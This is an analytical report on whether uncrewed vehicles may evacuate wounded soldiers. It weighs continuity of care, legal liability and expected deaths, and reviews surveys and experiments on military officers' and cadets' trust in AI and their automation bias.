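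According to Scharre, the NATO study took three years, had 13 American participants, and found no reason for a blanket ban. Some uncrewed vehicles might be unsafe for casualties and others might not, so officials should judge each one separately. That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that any particular vehicle is safe. Ramiccio and Scharre both rely on the study, and Ramiccio helped write it, so their agreement adds little independent support.

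The group also expected people to accept uncrewed evacuation as they became familiar with it. David Lam, a retired Army doctor and medical historian who edited the report, compared uncrewed evacuation with the motor ambulance. In 1903, when someone proposed carrying casualties in motor vehicles, a critic replied that, on cost and safety, "nothing has been found to equal the force of the horse." The critic also predicted that the car would frighten patients who were already nervous. Lam could not find the quotation's original source.

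This is plausible as a prediction about attitudes. Ramiccio expects some people to react to uncrewed evacuation with "absolute horror", and he grants that they are trying to protect the casualty. But the history of the motor ambulance gives a policy maker little reason to approve a machine now. People remember the motor ambulance because it succeeded, and sceptics were presumably just as dismissive of inventions that failed. Engines also became more reliable after 1903, so later acceptance reflected better vehicles as well as familiarity. If familiarity alone were enough, people could also come to accept a bad rescue robot.

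### The casualty alone

The Army medical department's main ethical objection was that evacuation on an uncrewed vehicle breaks continuity of care, the principle that treatment, once begun, should continue until the patient reaches a higher level of care. Ramiccio states the objection fairly and adds a harsher version, in which a medic who treats a soldier and then loads them onto an uncrewed vehicle has abandoned a patient.

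Ramiccio's main reply is that an automatic device under the stretcher could ventilate and monitor the casualty during the journey. This depends on the device being reliable, and Scharre wrote in 2014 that no uncrewed vehicle could yet match the care of a medic on board. Ramiccio also suggests giving future vehicles a seat for an attendant. This would restore continuity of care, but it would also expose a person to the danger that justified using an uncrewed vehicle.

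He gives a better answer in his questions to decision makers, where he asks whether leaving a soldier unrecovered when a machine could have gone is itself a form of abandonment. The answer depends on who is with the casualty. A soldier lying alone in a crater is receiving no care that an uncrewed vehicle would interrupt. If a medic is present but has run out of blood, evacuation may help the casualty more than the medic can. A medic with five other casualties would abandon them by riding along with the sixth. The objection is strongest when a medic is treating the casualty effectively and a crewed ambulance is on its way. In that situation, none of Ramiccio's three principles clearly permits an uncrewed vehicle.

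In outline, Scharre proposes keeping the ban on purpose-built uncrewed ambulances until their care and safety at least match those of crewed ones. He would explicitly allow CASEVAC on a vehicle that was safe for people, if the commander judged that faster transport outweighed the temporary loss of care. He argues that an army which trusts commanders with life-and-death decisions in combat should trust them with this one. But a commander who knows tactics may know very little about how long a patient with a chest wound can go without attention. It seems better for the commander to ask a medic first, as one does in Parker's example before deciding to fly a soldier with a wounded limb back to base.

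Hicks and Stoodley address medical standards by treating "casualties as cargo", so that MEDEVAC standards don't apply until the casualty reaches a crewed aircraft. This may be legally sound, but it doesn't help the patient, who needs the same care whatever the flight is called. They also want the aircraft to be expendable, which only makes sense on the outward journey, before a casualty is aboard.

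The remaining objection is that the vehicle itself may harm the casualty. Ramiccio cites a 2004 study for the Federal Aviation Administration in which human error played a part in between 21% and 68% of drone accidents, and mechanical and electrical failure was an even bigger cause. He answers that reliability is improving, citing the Air Force's safety centre. Neither source helps much, because the first gives the causes of accidents but not how often drones crash, and neither shows how often a drone carrying a patient would be shot down. Hicks and Stoodley argue more convincingly that the drone should be compared with the crew who would actually fly. On a contaminated battlefield the pilots would be wearing gas masks, and a machine could well be safer.

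The 2013 memorandum required uncrewed vehicles to meet safety requirements at least as strict as those for piloted ones. The NATO group set a different condition, quoted by Parker, that uncrewed evacuation is permissible if it does not increase the relative risk to the casualty. Whether a vehicle meets this condition depends on what its risk is compared with. A vehicle that loses one patient in four compares very badly with a peacetime helicopter but may be a good choice for someone who will otherwise bleed to death.

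### Lawsuits and the Feres doctrine

Ramiccio also suggests that the Feres doctrine would protect commanders from lawsuits over uncrewed rescue. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court ruled that active-duty service members cannot hold the federal government liable for injuries that arise from their service.

Congress changed the law two years after Ramiccio's paper. Navy Times' *Explainer can you now sue the military for medical malpractice* (2019) reported that a new defence act let service members and their next of kin file claims over death or injury caused by military medical providers. Dewar, Boulter and colleagues, in *The changing landscape of military medical malpractice*, call this the first change to the precedent. The Congressional Research Service (2021) explains that the House of Representatives had passed a version that would have allowed lawsuits, but the final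 act only lets people request compensation from the Secretary of Defense.

The new procedure would probably not cover most deaths on an uncrewed evacuation vehicle. The statute, *10 U.S.C. § 2733a*, applies to malpractice by a Defense Department health care provider, and a ground commander who sends a cargo robot is not obviously one. In a lawyer's column, *Service members now may seek justice for medical malpractice*, Cronin (2020) describes the change as a victory for people harmed by negligence at military facilities, off the battlefield. It is less clear whether the procedure would cover a mistake by a military doctor in a hospital who supervised a patient's drugs by radio link.

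Contractors may be more exposed to lawsuits, because the Feres doctrine does not necessarily bar malpractice suits against independent contractors whom the military hires to provide care, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company that monitored patients remotely might count as one. Equipment makers have a separate defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned in a crashed helicopter. The Supreme Court protected manufacturers that follow reasonably precise government specifications and warn of dangers they know about.

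Ramiccio's legal point mostly still holds under the new law, at least for commanders, but it is a poor answer to the objection he uses it against. Medical ethics includes a duty not to harm patients, usually called non-maleficence. Ramiccio instead writes "malfeasance", which means wrongdoing by an official, and then offers protection from claims of malfeasance. Protection from lawsuits does not lessen the injuries of a casualty whom the vehicle tips into a ditch. If anything, the doctrine is a reason to ask for more evidence before approval, because soldiers harmed by a bad decision will have little chance to challenge it in court.

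### Counting expected deaths

Ramiccio's missing metric could be expected deaths, the average number of people who would die if the same situation arose many times. In an invented example, a wounded soldier has a 20% chance of surviving if everyone waits. A crew of four could attempt a rescue that would raise this to 70%, but each of them would have an 8% chance of being killed. An uncrewed vehicle would complete the trip 75% of the time, and 80% of the casualties it delivered would live, which gives the soldier a 60% chance of surviving (0.75 × 0.80).

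| Option | Casualty's chance of survival | Expected casualty deaths | Expected crew deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Crewed rescue, 8% risk to each of four crew | 70% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Uncrewed vehicle | 60% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Crewed rescue, 1% risk to each of four crew | 70% | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.34 |

The uncrewed vehicle is the best choice when each crew member's risk is 8%, the crewed rescue is best at 1%, and the two are equal at 2.5%. An official who approved uncrewed rescue for every dangerous mission would therefore lose lives on the less dangerous ones.

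The calculation counts every death equally and ignores injuries. It assumes that the casualty dies whenever the uncrewed vehicle fails, and that loading or recovering the vehicle puts nobody else at risk. The 70% figure already accounts for crews who never get through, and the 20% figure accounts for any help that might arrive later.

Ramiccio's own test would not identify the best option here. He asks whether a rescue attempt risks harming more people than would be lost without it. The crewed rescue passes even at 8% risk, because it would cause an expected 0.32 crew deaths and prevent 0.50 casualty deaths, so the commander could send the crew. But the uncrewed vehicle would save more lives overall. The principle of necessity would also lead to the wrong choice, because it allows the machine only when nobody else can go.

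For the casualty, however, a crewed rescue is better by ten percentage points, whatever happens to the crew. The NATO group's condition forbids the uncrewed vehicle in this example if it means that the casualty's risk must be no higher than in a crewed rescue, but easily allows it if the comparison is with waiting. A policy maker who adopts the condition has to say which comparison is meant, and one who chooses the uncrewed vehicle to protect the crew should admit that this adds to the casualty's risk.

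The result depends on when failures happen, how many casualties are carried, and whether an attendant rides along. If every failure happened on the way out, the casualty would be left waiting with a 20% chance of survival instead of dead in an overturned vehicle, and expected deaths would fall from 0.40 to 0.35. If either vehicle could carry four casualties at the same risks, crewed rescue would have fewer expected deaths even with the crew's risk at 8% (1.52 against 1.60), because the danger to the crew would stay the same while their better care would help four casualties instead of one. If Ramiccio's attendant rode along at the crew's 8% risk, survival among delivered casualties would have to rise from 80% to about 91% to offset the added risk.

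Ramiccio assumes that the vehicle has already passed its tests, but a certificate that it met its specification contains neither the 75% nor the 80%. How precise these figures need to be depends on the risk to a crew. At 8% crew risk, the uncrewed vehicle is the better choice if it completes more than 47.5% of its trips. If it completed 15 of 20 realistic trial runs, its true completion rate would plausibly lie between about 51% and 91%, and the low end of that range is just above the 47.5% needed. At 1% crew risk, it would need to complete more than 82.5% of its trips, and 20 runs could not settle whether it would.

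A decision maker would need four estimates: the casualty's chance of survival if left in place, by wound and by hour; the danger to a crew on that route; how often the uncrewed vehicle completes each leg under fire and jamming; and how many patients survive the ride unattended. Testers can measure the completion rate with a weighted dummy on the stretcher, but it would be unethical to send badly wounded people off alone to measure survival. The survival rate would have to come from wartime records, including those of ordinary CASEVAC, where soldiers have long ridden in the backs of trucks with nobody to treat them.

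## Surveys of officers' trust in military AI

An official with good estimates of how many lives an uncrewed vehicle would save could still refuse to approve it because they distrust the machine. Few researchers have asked senior officers what would change their minds. In *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, a review of British policy, Krause (2021) called the evidence on trust within the armed forces "significantly under-researched".

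In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers studying there and at the Naval War College (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Most were between 36 and 55 years old and had served for decades. The American military draws its generals and admirals from this group, so some of them will later approve new systems or command the forces that use them. This makes the sample closer than most to the policy makers and commanders this report covers.

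### How a conjoint survey works

An officer asked directly whether human control of AI matters will probably say yes, because that is the respectable answer. In a conjoint survey, which is less direct, the researcher describes a system with several features, asks for an overall rating, then changes the features at random and asks again.

Lushenko told the officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against "a peer adversary". They then read how the army used the technology and with what results, and rated their trust in it from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Each officer rated nine scenarios, all built from the same nine features. The table shows two scenarios an officer could have seen.

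| Feature | One scenario | Another scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ground | Air |
| Purpose | Protection | Strikes |
| Precision | Highest | Lowest |
| Autonomy | Human and machine share control | Full |
| Civilian casualties | 0–2 | 20–22 |
| Soldiers saved | 20–22 | 200–220 |
| Contribution to the mission | Medium | High |
| Regulation | International | None |
| Another country that uses it | France | China |

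If the officer rates the protective ground system 4 and the strike aircraft 2, those two answers don't show whether the strikes, the autonomy or the lack of regulation lowered the second rating. But the features vary at random, so hundreds of scenarios with full autonomy will have roughly the same mix of other features as hundreds with shared control. If the average ratings of the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is due to the level of autonomy.

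Random mixing also produces some strange machines, as Lushenko concedes, such as a radio relay that causes civilian casualties.

The 2026 article does not give the number of respondents in its main text, but *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports "nearly 100" high-quality responses and more than 800 ratings. At nine ratings each, that is at least 89 officers. They were a convenience sample of people the researcher could easily reach, so they may not represent American officers in general. Their answers were fairly consistent. When Lushenko showed them one scenario both before and after the other nine, the two ratings agreed 87% of the time.

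### What raised and lowered the officers' trust

Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting one and dividing by four, so a rating of 3 becomes 0.50. Each average below covers all scenarios with the listed feature, whatever their other features. The last column shows the averages on the scale the officers used.

| Feature of the scenario | Average trust (0–1) | On the five-point scale |
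|---|---|---|
| Shared control | 0.68 | 3.72 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 | 3.36 |
| Highest precision | 0.70 | 3.80 |
| Middle precision | 0.62 | 3.48 |
| Lowest precision | 0.59 | 3.36 |
| Intelligence collection | 0.68 | 3.72 |
| Protection | 0.66 | 3.64 |
| High contribution to the mission | 0.67 | 3.68 |
| Fewest soldiers saved | 0.58 | 3.32 |
| Heaviest civilian casualties | 0.47 | 2.88 |
| International regulation | 0.67 | 3.68 |
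| American regulation | 0.66 | 3.64 |

Officers rated fully autonomous systems 0.36 of a point lower than systems with shared control, as if about one officer in three had marked them down by a single step. The difference is real but modest, and even fully autonomous systems scored a little above the midpoint. The officers' written comments sound harsher than their ratings. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added that AI was a big part of the future anyway.

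Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control. They seem to have wanted the machine to do some of the work. The survey does not show how they wanted the work divided, because shared control could mean that an operator must approve each action or has ten seconds to veto it.

Civilian casualties affected officers' trust much more than autonomy did. The highest casualty level lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest (0–2 casualties), or about one and a quarter points on the original scale. This was more than three times the effect of full autonomy. Several officers said they weighed civilian deaths against soldiers saved. One would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

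The system's purpose had a smaller effect. Officers trusted a system used for intelligence more than one used for strikes by 0.07, or 0.28 of a point. They trusted a system used for protection more than one used for strikes by 0.05, but the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker. Purpose also interacted with autonomy, since trust fell particularly when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. One officer wanted strike systems with no accountable human to be more than 95% accurate. The comment closest to casualty care came from another officer, who wrote of trusting AI more for "operations other than strikes, like humanitarian relief".

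International regulation raised trust by 0.09 to 0.10 compared with no regulation. American regulation raised it almost as much, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Lushenko emphasises international regulation, and one officer argued that it was needed to ensure compliance with international law, but it is safer to conclude that officers wanted these systems regulated and had little preference about who regulated them.

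The result about Congress is weaker. Officers who favoured congressional approval for the military use of AI rated the systems 0.14 higher, but this difference met only the loosest of the article's thresholds for statistical significance. Congressional approval was also not one of the nine features. Lushenko asked about it after the scenarios, so the finding compares officers who held different opinions and may have differed in other ways too. Lushenko suggests that approval by politicians may help to shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and a commander sending a wounded soldier off alone might well want such protection, but the survey didn't test it.

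Officers' trust did not differ detectably by platform or by which other country used the system. It averaged about 0.65 whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, and whether the other user was China or France. With fewer than 100 officers, the survey could have missed small effects, but it gives no reason to expect officers to trust a ground robot more than a drone before they know what each can do.

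Lushenko presents these findings as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, the "war room" of the title. However, the officers read about a technology that army forces were using against an enemy, and in 2024 Lushenko said the same survey was about trust on the battlefield. In the later article, he argues that officers probably draw on the same considerations at every level of war. The battlefield interpretation is more useful for casualty care, because a rescue robot is much more like a new piece of army equipment than an adviser on whether to go to war.

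A more serious problem is that the scenario told the officers how many civilians the system had harmed and how many soldiers it had saved. Lushenko defines trust in terms of the expectation that a technology will perform reliably, but these officers already knew the results. Some of their ratings may therefore measure approval of the outcome rather than trust. An official deciding whether to approve a rescue vehicle would have only trials and estimates to go on.

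### Supporting a system without trusting it

Lushenko ran another experiment at the same two colleges in the same month, and this one distinguished trust from support (Lushenko 2023, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). Each officer read one scenario and rated both their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five. The scenarios differed in whether the AI served tactical or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine had oversight. A comparison group read a version that specified neither.

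Officers trusted and supported strategic AI under machine oversight the least. Trust in it was 18.8% lower than in the comparison group, and support was 18.3% lower. Under human oversight, trust in strategic AI was 10.5% lower. Support for tactical AI under machine oversight, which Lushenko calls "minotaur warfare", was about 6.5% higher than in the comparison group, and officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it.

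Lushenko's explanation is that officers may feel obliged to embrace kinds of warfare they don't believe in. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, he blamed a belief among military leaders that AI will fundamentally change warfare and that the United States must use it to stay ahead.

Another, less troubling explanation is that an officer can sensibly support a machine that often fails if every alternative is worse, even without trusting it to perform well.

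Whichever explanation is right, approval is poor evidence of trust. A policy maker could approve a mild form of minotaur warfare, such as a triage system that tells medics whom to treat next, without trusting the system.

In the experiment, officers who feared that the United States would fall behind other countries in AI trusted the technology more. This is hard to reconcile with the conjoint survey, in which naming China or Russia as a user made no difference. The conjoint result is stronger evidence about the effect of a rival's adoption because Lushenko assigned the countries at random, whereas the officers already held their fears before the experiment. Officers with more education trusted AI less, so a ministry may not be able to increase trust in rescue robots by educating its officers.

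### Cadets and British officers

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 American cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. Lushenko reported in 2024 that the cadets trusted AI-enhanced technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

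If cadets are equally tolerant of errors in casualty care, the people who work with the machines will be less wary of them than the officials who approve them. An official might approve a triage aid with a known weakness, believing that any sensible medic would watch for it, as the official would.

Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow wrote about cadets' trust at greater length in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024). Discussing that research on the podcast, Sparrow warned senior commanders against assuming that younger people feel as they do, and objected to simply deferring to "digital natives", people who grew up with computers. Familiarity with a technology may help people understand it, or it may just stop them from noticing what was wrong with it. The same doubt applies to the hope that soldiers will come to accept uncrewed evacuation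 as they once accepted the motor ambulance.

Australian cadets had been more reserved four years earlier, at least about machines that use force. For *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt (2020) surveyed more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019, nearly all aged 18 to 24. They described robots with four degrees of independence and asked respondents how willing they would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission".

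Only 3.3% of respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with a robot whose operator controlled every function, and 6% with one that performed some programmed functions by itself but stayed under human control. When the robot could make programmed decisions about using force within set areas, only 51.7% were willing or somewhat willing. The last robot met common definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon. The share who would not deploy beside it was 41.9% among navy midshipmen, 48.2% among army cadets and 50% among air force cadets. Weighted by group size, that is about 47%, and the rest were willing or unsure. Galliott and Wyatt nevertheless write that a majority would not deploy beside it.

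The biggest change in the cadets' answers came when the robot began to make decisions about force, not when it first acted on its own. An evacuation vehicle that chooses its own route might therefore meet little resistance, although the cadets were judging whether to serve beside a machine, not whether to be carried by one as a casualty. They might also have objected to a machine that decides who is treated first, since it makes life-and-death decisions even though it carries no weapon.

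Galliott and Wyatt also asked which possible benefits of autonomous systems influenced the cadets' views. Between 83% and 89% rated reducing harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians as important, while only 26.5% said the same of saving money. These priorities favour rescue machines, because the main argument for them is that they reduce the danger to rescuers. Fewer than 12% gave much weight to reducing harm to enemy combatants, which worried Galliott and Wyatt, who recommended more ethics training. If a robot can also carry wounded prisoners, officials would be unwise to let operators' preferences decide what priority those prisoners get.

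There is less evidence on British officers. Lushenko cites research by Miron and colleagues (2025), which found that senior officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College also relied on a defined set of considerations, largely the same ones as the Americans. He reports no figures from it, and the two groups could still disagree about how much precision or human control is enough.

### Ground controllers and the drone dispute

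Controllers who direct air strikes close to friendly troops make decisions more like those of a commander with a casualty, because a mistake can kill people on their own side within minutes. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American controllers and observers of this kind about drones, publishing a first account in *Foreign Affairs* in 2017 and the academic version, *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*, in 2019. According to Lushenko's summary, the controllers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire.

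Human pilots flew these drones remotely, so the controllers' doubts can't have come from a machine making the decisions. They can't have come from novelty alone either, because drones had by then been an accepted tool of American military policy for some 15 years, as Macdonald and Schneider noted in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018). Some interviewees pictured the pilots as "coffee-drinking gamers" with no emotional connection to the troops below.

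Drone operators and others disputed the finding. A reply in War on the Rocks criticized Macdonald and Schneider for not specifying how many of the controllers had ever called in close air support from a drone. None of the people they quoted mentioned having done so. According to the reply, drone crews care about close air support more than any other mission, and react to it emotionally and physically. If most of the controllers had no experience of close air support from drones, the survey measured the drone's reputation among them, and experience might have changed their minds.

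Another reply in War on the Rocks cited a unit commander in the battle for Raqqa, Syria, who spoke of "endless demand" for close air support from drones although other aircraft were available. The writers took this as proof that troops preferred drones. The evidence is weaker than that, because the remark came from an Air Force news release and demand measures reliance rather than preference. Troops may have asked for drones because they could stay overhead for hours, and still have wanted a pilot above them at the worst moment. The reply is more persuasive in suggesting that better training and technology had already made the survey out of date.

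In a third response, the Washington think tank CNAS (2018) accepted that troops had real concerns but argued that engineers could solve many of them. Drone pilots had a sharp but narrow "soda straw" view of the battlefield, while a pilot in a cockpit could take in the surroundings. CNAS said better drones would fix this. If CNAS was right, some of the distrust was well calibrated, because the controllers had noticed a real weakness in the drones.

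Like controllers calling in close air support, medics and commanders may prefer a crewed aircraft when the shooting is heaviest, which is when sending a crewed helicopter makes least sense. The comparison is loose, however. Choosing a crewed aircraft gives the controller a pilot who can see more, but choosing a crewed rescue also exposes the crew to fire, so a commander may be more willing to send an uncrewed aircraft.

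### Applying the answers to casualty care

As far as their published results show, none of these surveys asked about evacuation or triage. Anyone who uses them to predict trust in a rescue robot has to assume that officers would judge it by standards similar to those they applied to the systems in the surveys.

On that assumption, a rescue robot starts with an advantage because it isn't a weapon. Galliott and Wyatt cite a 2016 study by the political scientist Michael Horowitz in which opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than remote-controlled ones. The war college ratings suggest the advantage may be modest, though. Ratings were about a fifth of a point higher for systems used for protection than for those used for strikes, while the difference between the lowest and highest precision was more than twice as large.

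Full autonomy will probably reduce officers' trust in a rescue robot, and human oversight will probably increase it. The reduction may be smaller than 0.36 of a point, since the officers objected most to autonomous systems that carried out strikes. But jamming can cut off human oversight, so a policy maker who approves a robot because a human supervises it is also approving its unsupervised behavior, and should want that behavior tested.

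The surveys don't show whose oversight would satisfy officers. An operator may be able to steer a vehicle out of a ditch without knowing that the patient has stopped breathing. A doctor watching the patient's vital signs on a screen could notice that but might have no control over the vehicle. The war college scenarios had no passenger, so the officers never had to choose between oversight by an operator and oversight by a doctor.

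Officers might react to patients harmed by a machine much as they did to civilian casualties, which moved them strongly. Or they might see risk to a wounded soldier as part of war, in a way that risk to a civilian is not. The two assumptions lead to very different forecasts of how officers would react to the first death of a patient in a robot's care.

All the surveys also measured what people said about their trust, with no time pressure and nothing at stake. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. The war college officers answered in October 2023, the Australians in 2019 and the ground controllers earlier still. AI has become far more capable since then, and Ukrainian forces have begun to use robots to move their wounded. Officers' trust may have risen because the systems work better, or fallen because officers have seen them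 fail.

An adapted conjoint survey would suit casualty care well. The scenarios could vary the share of trips the vehicle completes, the patient's chance of surviving the ride, whether anyone can intervene, and what happens when the link fails. They would also need to include the alternative, which Lushenko's scenarios lacked: a crew at 8% risk, a crew at 1% risk, or no rescue before dark. Officers could then say whether the armed forces should be allowed to own the vehicle and whether they themselves would send it for the casualty described.

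## Experiments on when soldiers follow a machine's advice

Experiments are better evidence of reliance than surveys, which can't show whether officers who say they trust a machine would follow its advice. In an experiment, researchers can watch what people do when a machine disagrees with them and, if the right answer is known, tell whether following the machine was a mistake. However, the experiments described here concern aircraft, sonar scans and gunmen rather than casualties.

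### An aircraft test at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report a test of 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets volunteered from a compulsory course and earned a little course credit for taking part. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. This group had taken the same test in 2022 for an earlier study, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

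Participants saw a picture of an aircraft for a few seconds and decided whether it was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. After each first answer, a message usually gave a second opinion from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The message described this teammate as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing. Participants then kept their first answer or changed it.

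Neither adviser was real, and the researchers randomly chose which one to present, how to describe it and whether its advice was right. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) called the adviser a chatbot, but the cadets only read a short message and did not talk with it.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias by counting how often participants switched from their own answer to the AI's wrong one. They used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

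| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer after human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed answer, adviser well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier AI trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

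The last two rows describe the same errors. The 3.9% and 9.0% include trials in which the AI was right, where nobody could make this mistake. The last row excludes those trials and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and AI background. By both measures, wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the public. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the cadets made only 20 of these errors.

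Elsewhere in their paper, Kahn and colleagues put the overall rate of changed answers at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about double the rates in the table, and do not explain the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public, so the comparison is more certain than the rates themselves.

Even the adjusted rates may understate the gap between the cadets and the public. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the public's first answers were right less often. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as during practice, cadets who started with the right answer and then received wrong advice gave up their answer about 11% of the time, compared with about 35% for the public.

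But the cadets may have resisted bad advice because they were good at recognising aircraft, rather than because they understood AI. With two possible answers, a practice score of 52% is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing lose nothing by deferring to a teammate who might know. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

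Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped, but acknowledge they can't prove it. Their data give the idea only weak support. Once they separated cadets from the public, background in AI did not predict whether a person would follow wrong advice. The cadets also differed from the comparison group in nationality and sex, and took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Testing the same soldiers before and after a course would be a much better test of whether training works.

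Stated trust predicted behaviour no better than background did. The cadets and the public scored almost the same on a scale of attitudes to AI (0.61 and 0.59 out of 1), but one group followed wrong advice more than twice as often as the other.

### The power of a test certificate

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. The difference between AI and human advisers was small and could easily be chance. The public reacted neither to how well tested the adviser was nor to whether it was an AI. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' confidence was justified, in line with how West Point tries to train them.

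The cadets' response was sensible given what they had read, but in this experiment the label "extensively tested" did not indicate greater accuracy. The researchers decided at random when the advice would be right, and both advisers were right about half the time.

Medics who react as the cadets did would follow a certified triage aid more often even if the certificate meant just as little.

The cadets also look better because the adviser was so inaccurate. Someone who is right 77% of the time should mostly ignore an adviser who is right 50% of the time, so reluctance to switch was a good policy here, but it would be a bad one with a machine more accurate than its user. Suppose the invented triage aid sorts 90 casualties in 100 correctly and the medic sorts 80. If the medic switched in only 11% of their disagreements, regardless of who was right, the pair would sort about 81 correctly, compared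 with 90 if the medic always followed the aid. The experiment shows that cadets defer less than young civilians do, but it can't show that they defer by the right amount, because no participant had an adviser worth deferring to.

### How often cadets refused good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. The 44.4% can't be a rate of refusal, so it doesn't show that future officers refuse good advice from a machine eleven times as often as they accept bad advice. Refusing good advice can be disastrous. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* disregarded correct information from their own ship's system and shot down an airliner.

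The percentages come from 229 of 516 trials for the cadets and 718 of 1,592 for the public. Those totals are about the size expected if they include every easier round with AI advice, right or wrong. Each cadet played five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI, which gives roughly 524 trials. The advice was right in about half of these rounds, or about 258 of the cadets' trials, so the 229 cases of "aversion" would be 89% of the trials in which the AI gave the cadets good advice.

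People can refuse good advice only if their first answer was wrong. If all 229 cases were refusals, the cadets' first answer must have been wrong in about nine out of ten of these trials, in rounds where they could check the aircraft for themselves. They had been right in 77% of practice rounds, and random guessing would have been right in half.

The likely cause is how Kahn and colleagues coded the answers. They define following the advice as switching to match it, so a cadet who answers "friendly", reads that the AI also identified the aircraft as friendly and keeps the answer does not count as following it. They describe selecting trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the counts suggest that they included cases of agreement and coded them as refusals.

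| First answer | AI's advice | Participant keeps the first answer | Apparent coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Refuses good advice | Algorithm aversion |
| Right | Right | Agrees with good advice | Algorithm aversion |
| Right | Wrong | Refuses bad advice | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Wrong | Agrees with bad advice | Correct rejection |

If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, only about 59 of their trials offered good advice they could refuse. That is 11% of all their trials, so their rate of true aversion would be at most roughly 11%, and lower if any cadet accepted a correction. By the same reasoning, the public's rate would be at most about 24%.

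The 44% figure therefore can't support two of the paper's conclusions, that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice and that West Point's training does not affect aversion. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. The automation bias figures don't have this problem, because people can switch to a wrong answer only if they disagreed with it at first.

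*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) defines aversion differently, as preferring a human to an algorithm even though algorithms generally perform better. The West Point data allow a fair test of that preference because the messages from the two advisers were otherwise identical, and the cadets showed no sign of preferring the human.

### Strikes and gunmen

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested Israeli soldiers with a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets and published the results as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). The two experiments included 2,015 military personnel in total, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI, according to Shereshevsky (2026) in *The Effect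 of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it closed when participants got more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

The Israelis may have differed from the cadets because the stakes were higher. Misidentifying a picture of an aircraft harms no one, whereas the Israelis were at least imagining civilian deaths, which also weighed heavily with the war college officers in Lushenko's survey. If so, commanders might be warier of a machine's advice about a dying soldier than the cadets were about aircraft. However, someone who doubts a targeting system can hold fire, but a medic has no such safe default, because a casualty may die if the medic does nothing.

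One commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether the soldiers behaved differently because they knew they were being studied, and pointed to reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved some AI-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting on this was probably wrong. The general worry is still reasonable, because soldiers in an experiment, unlike soldiers at war, make one decision at a time and have a reason to look careful.

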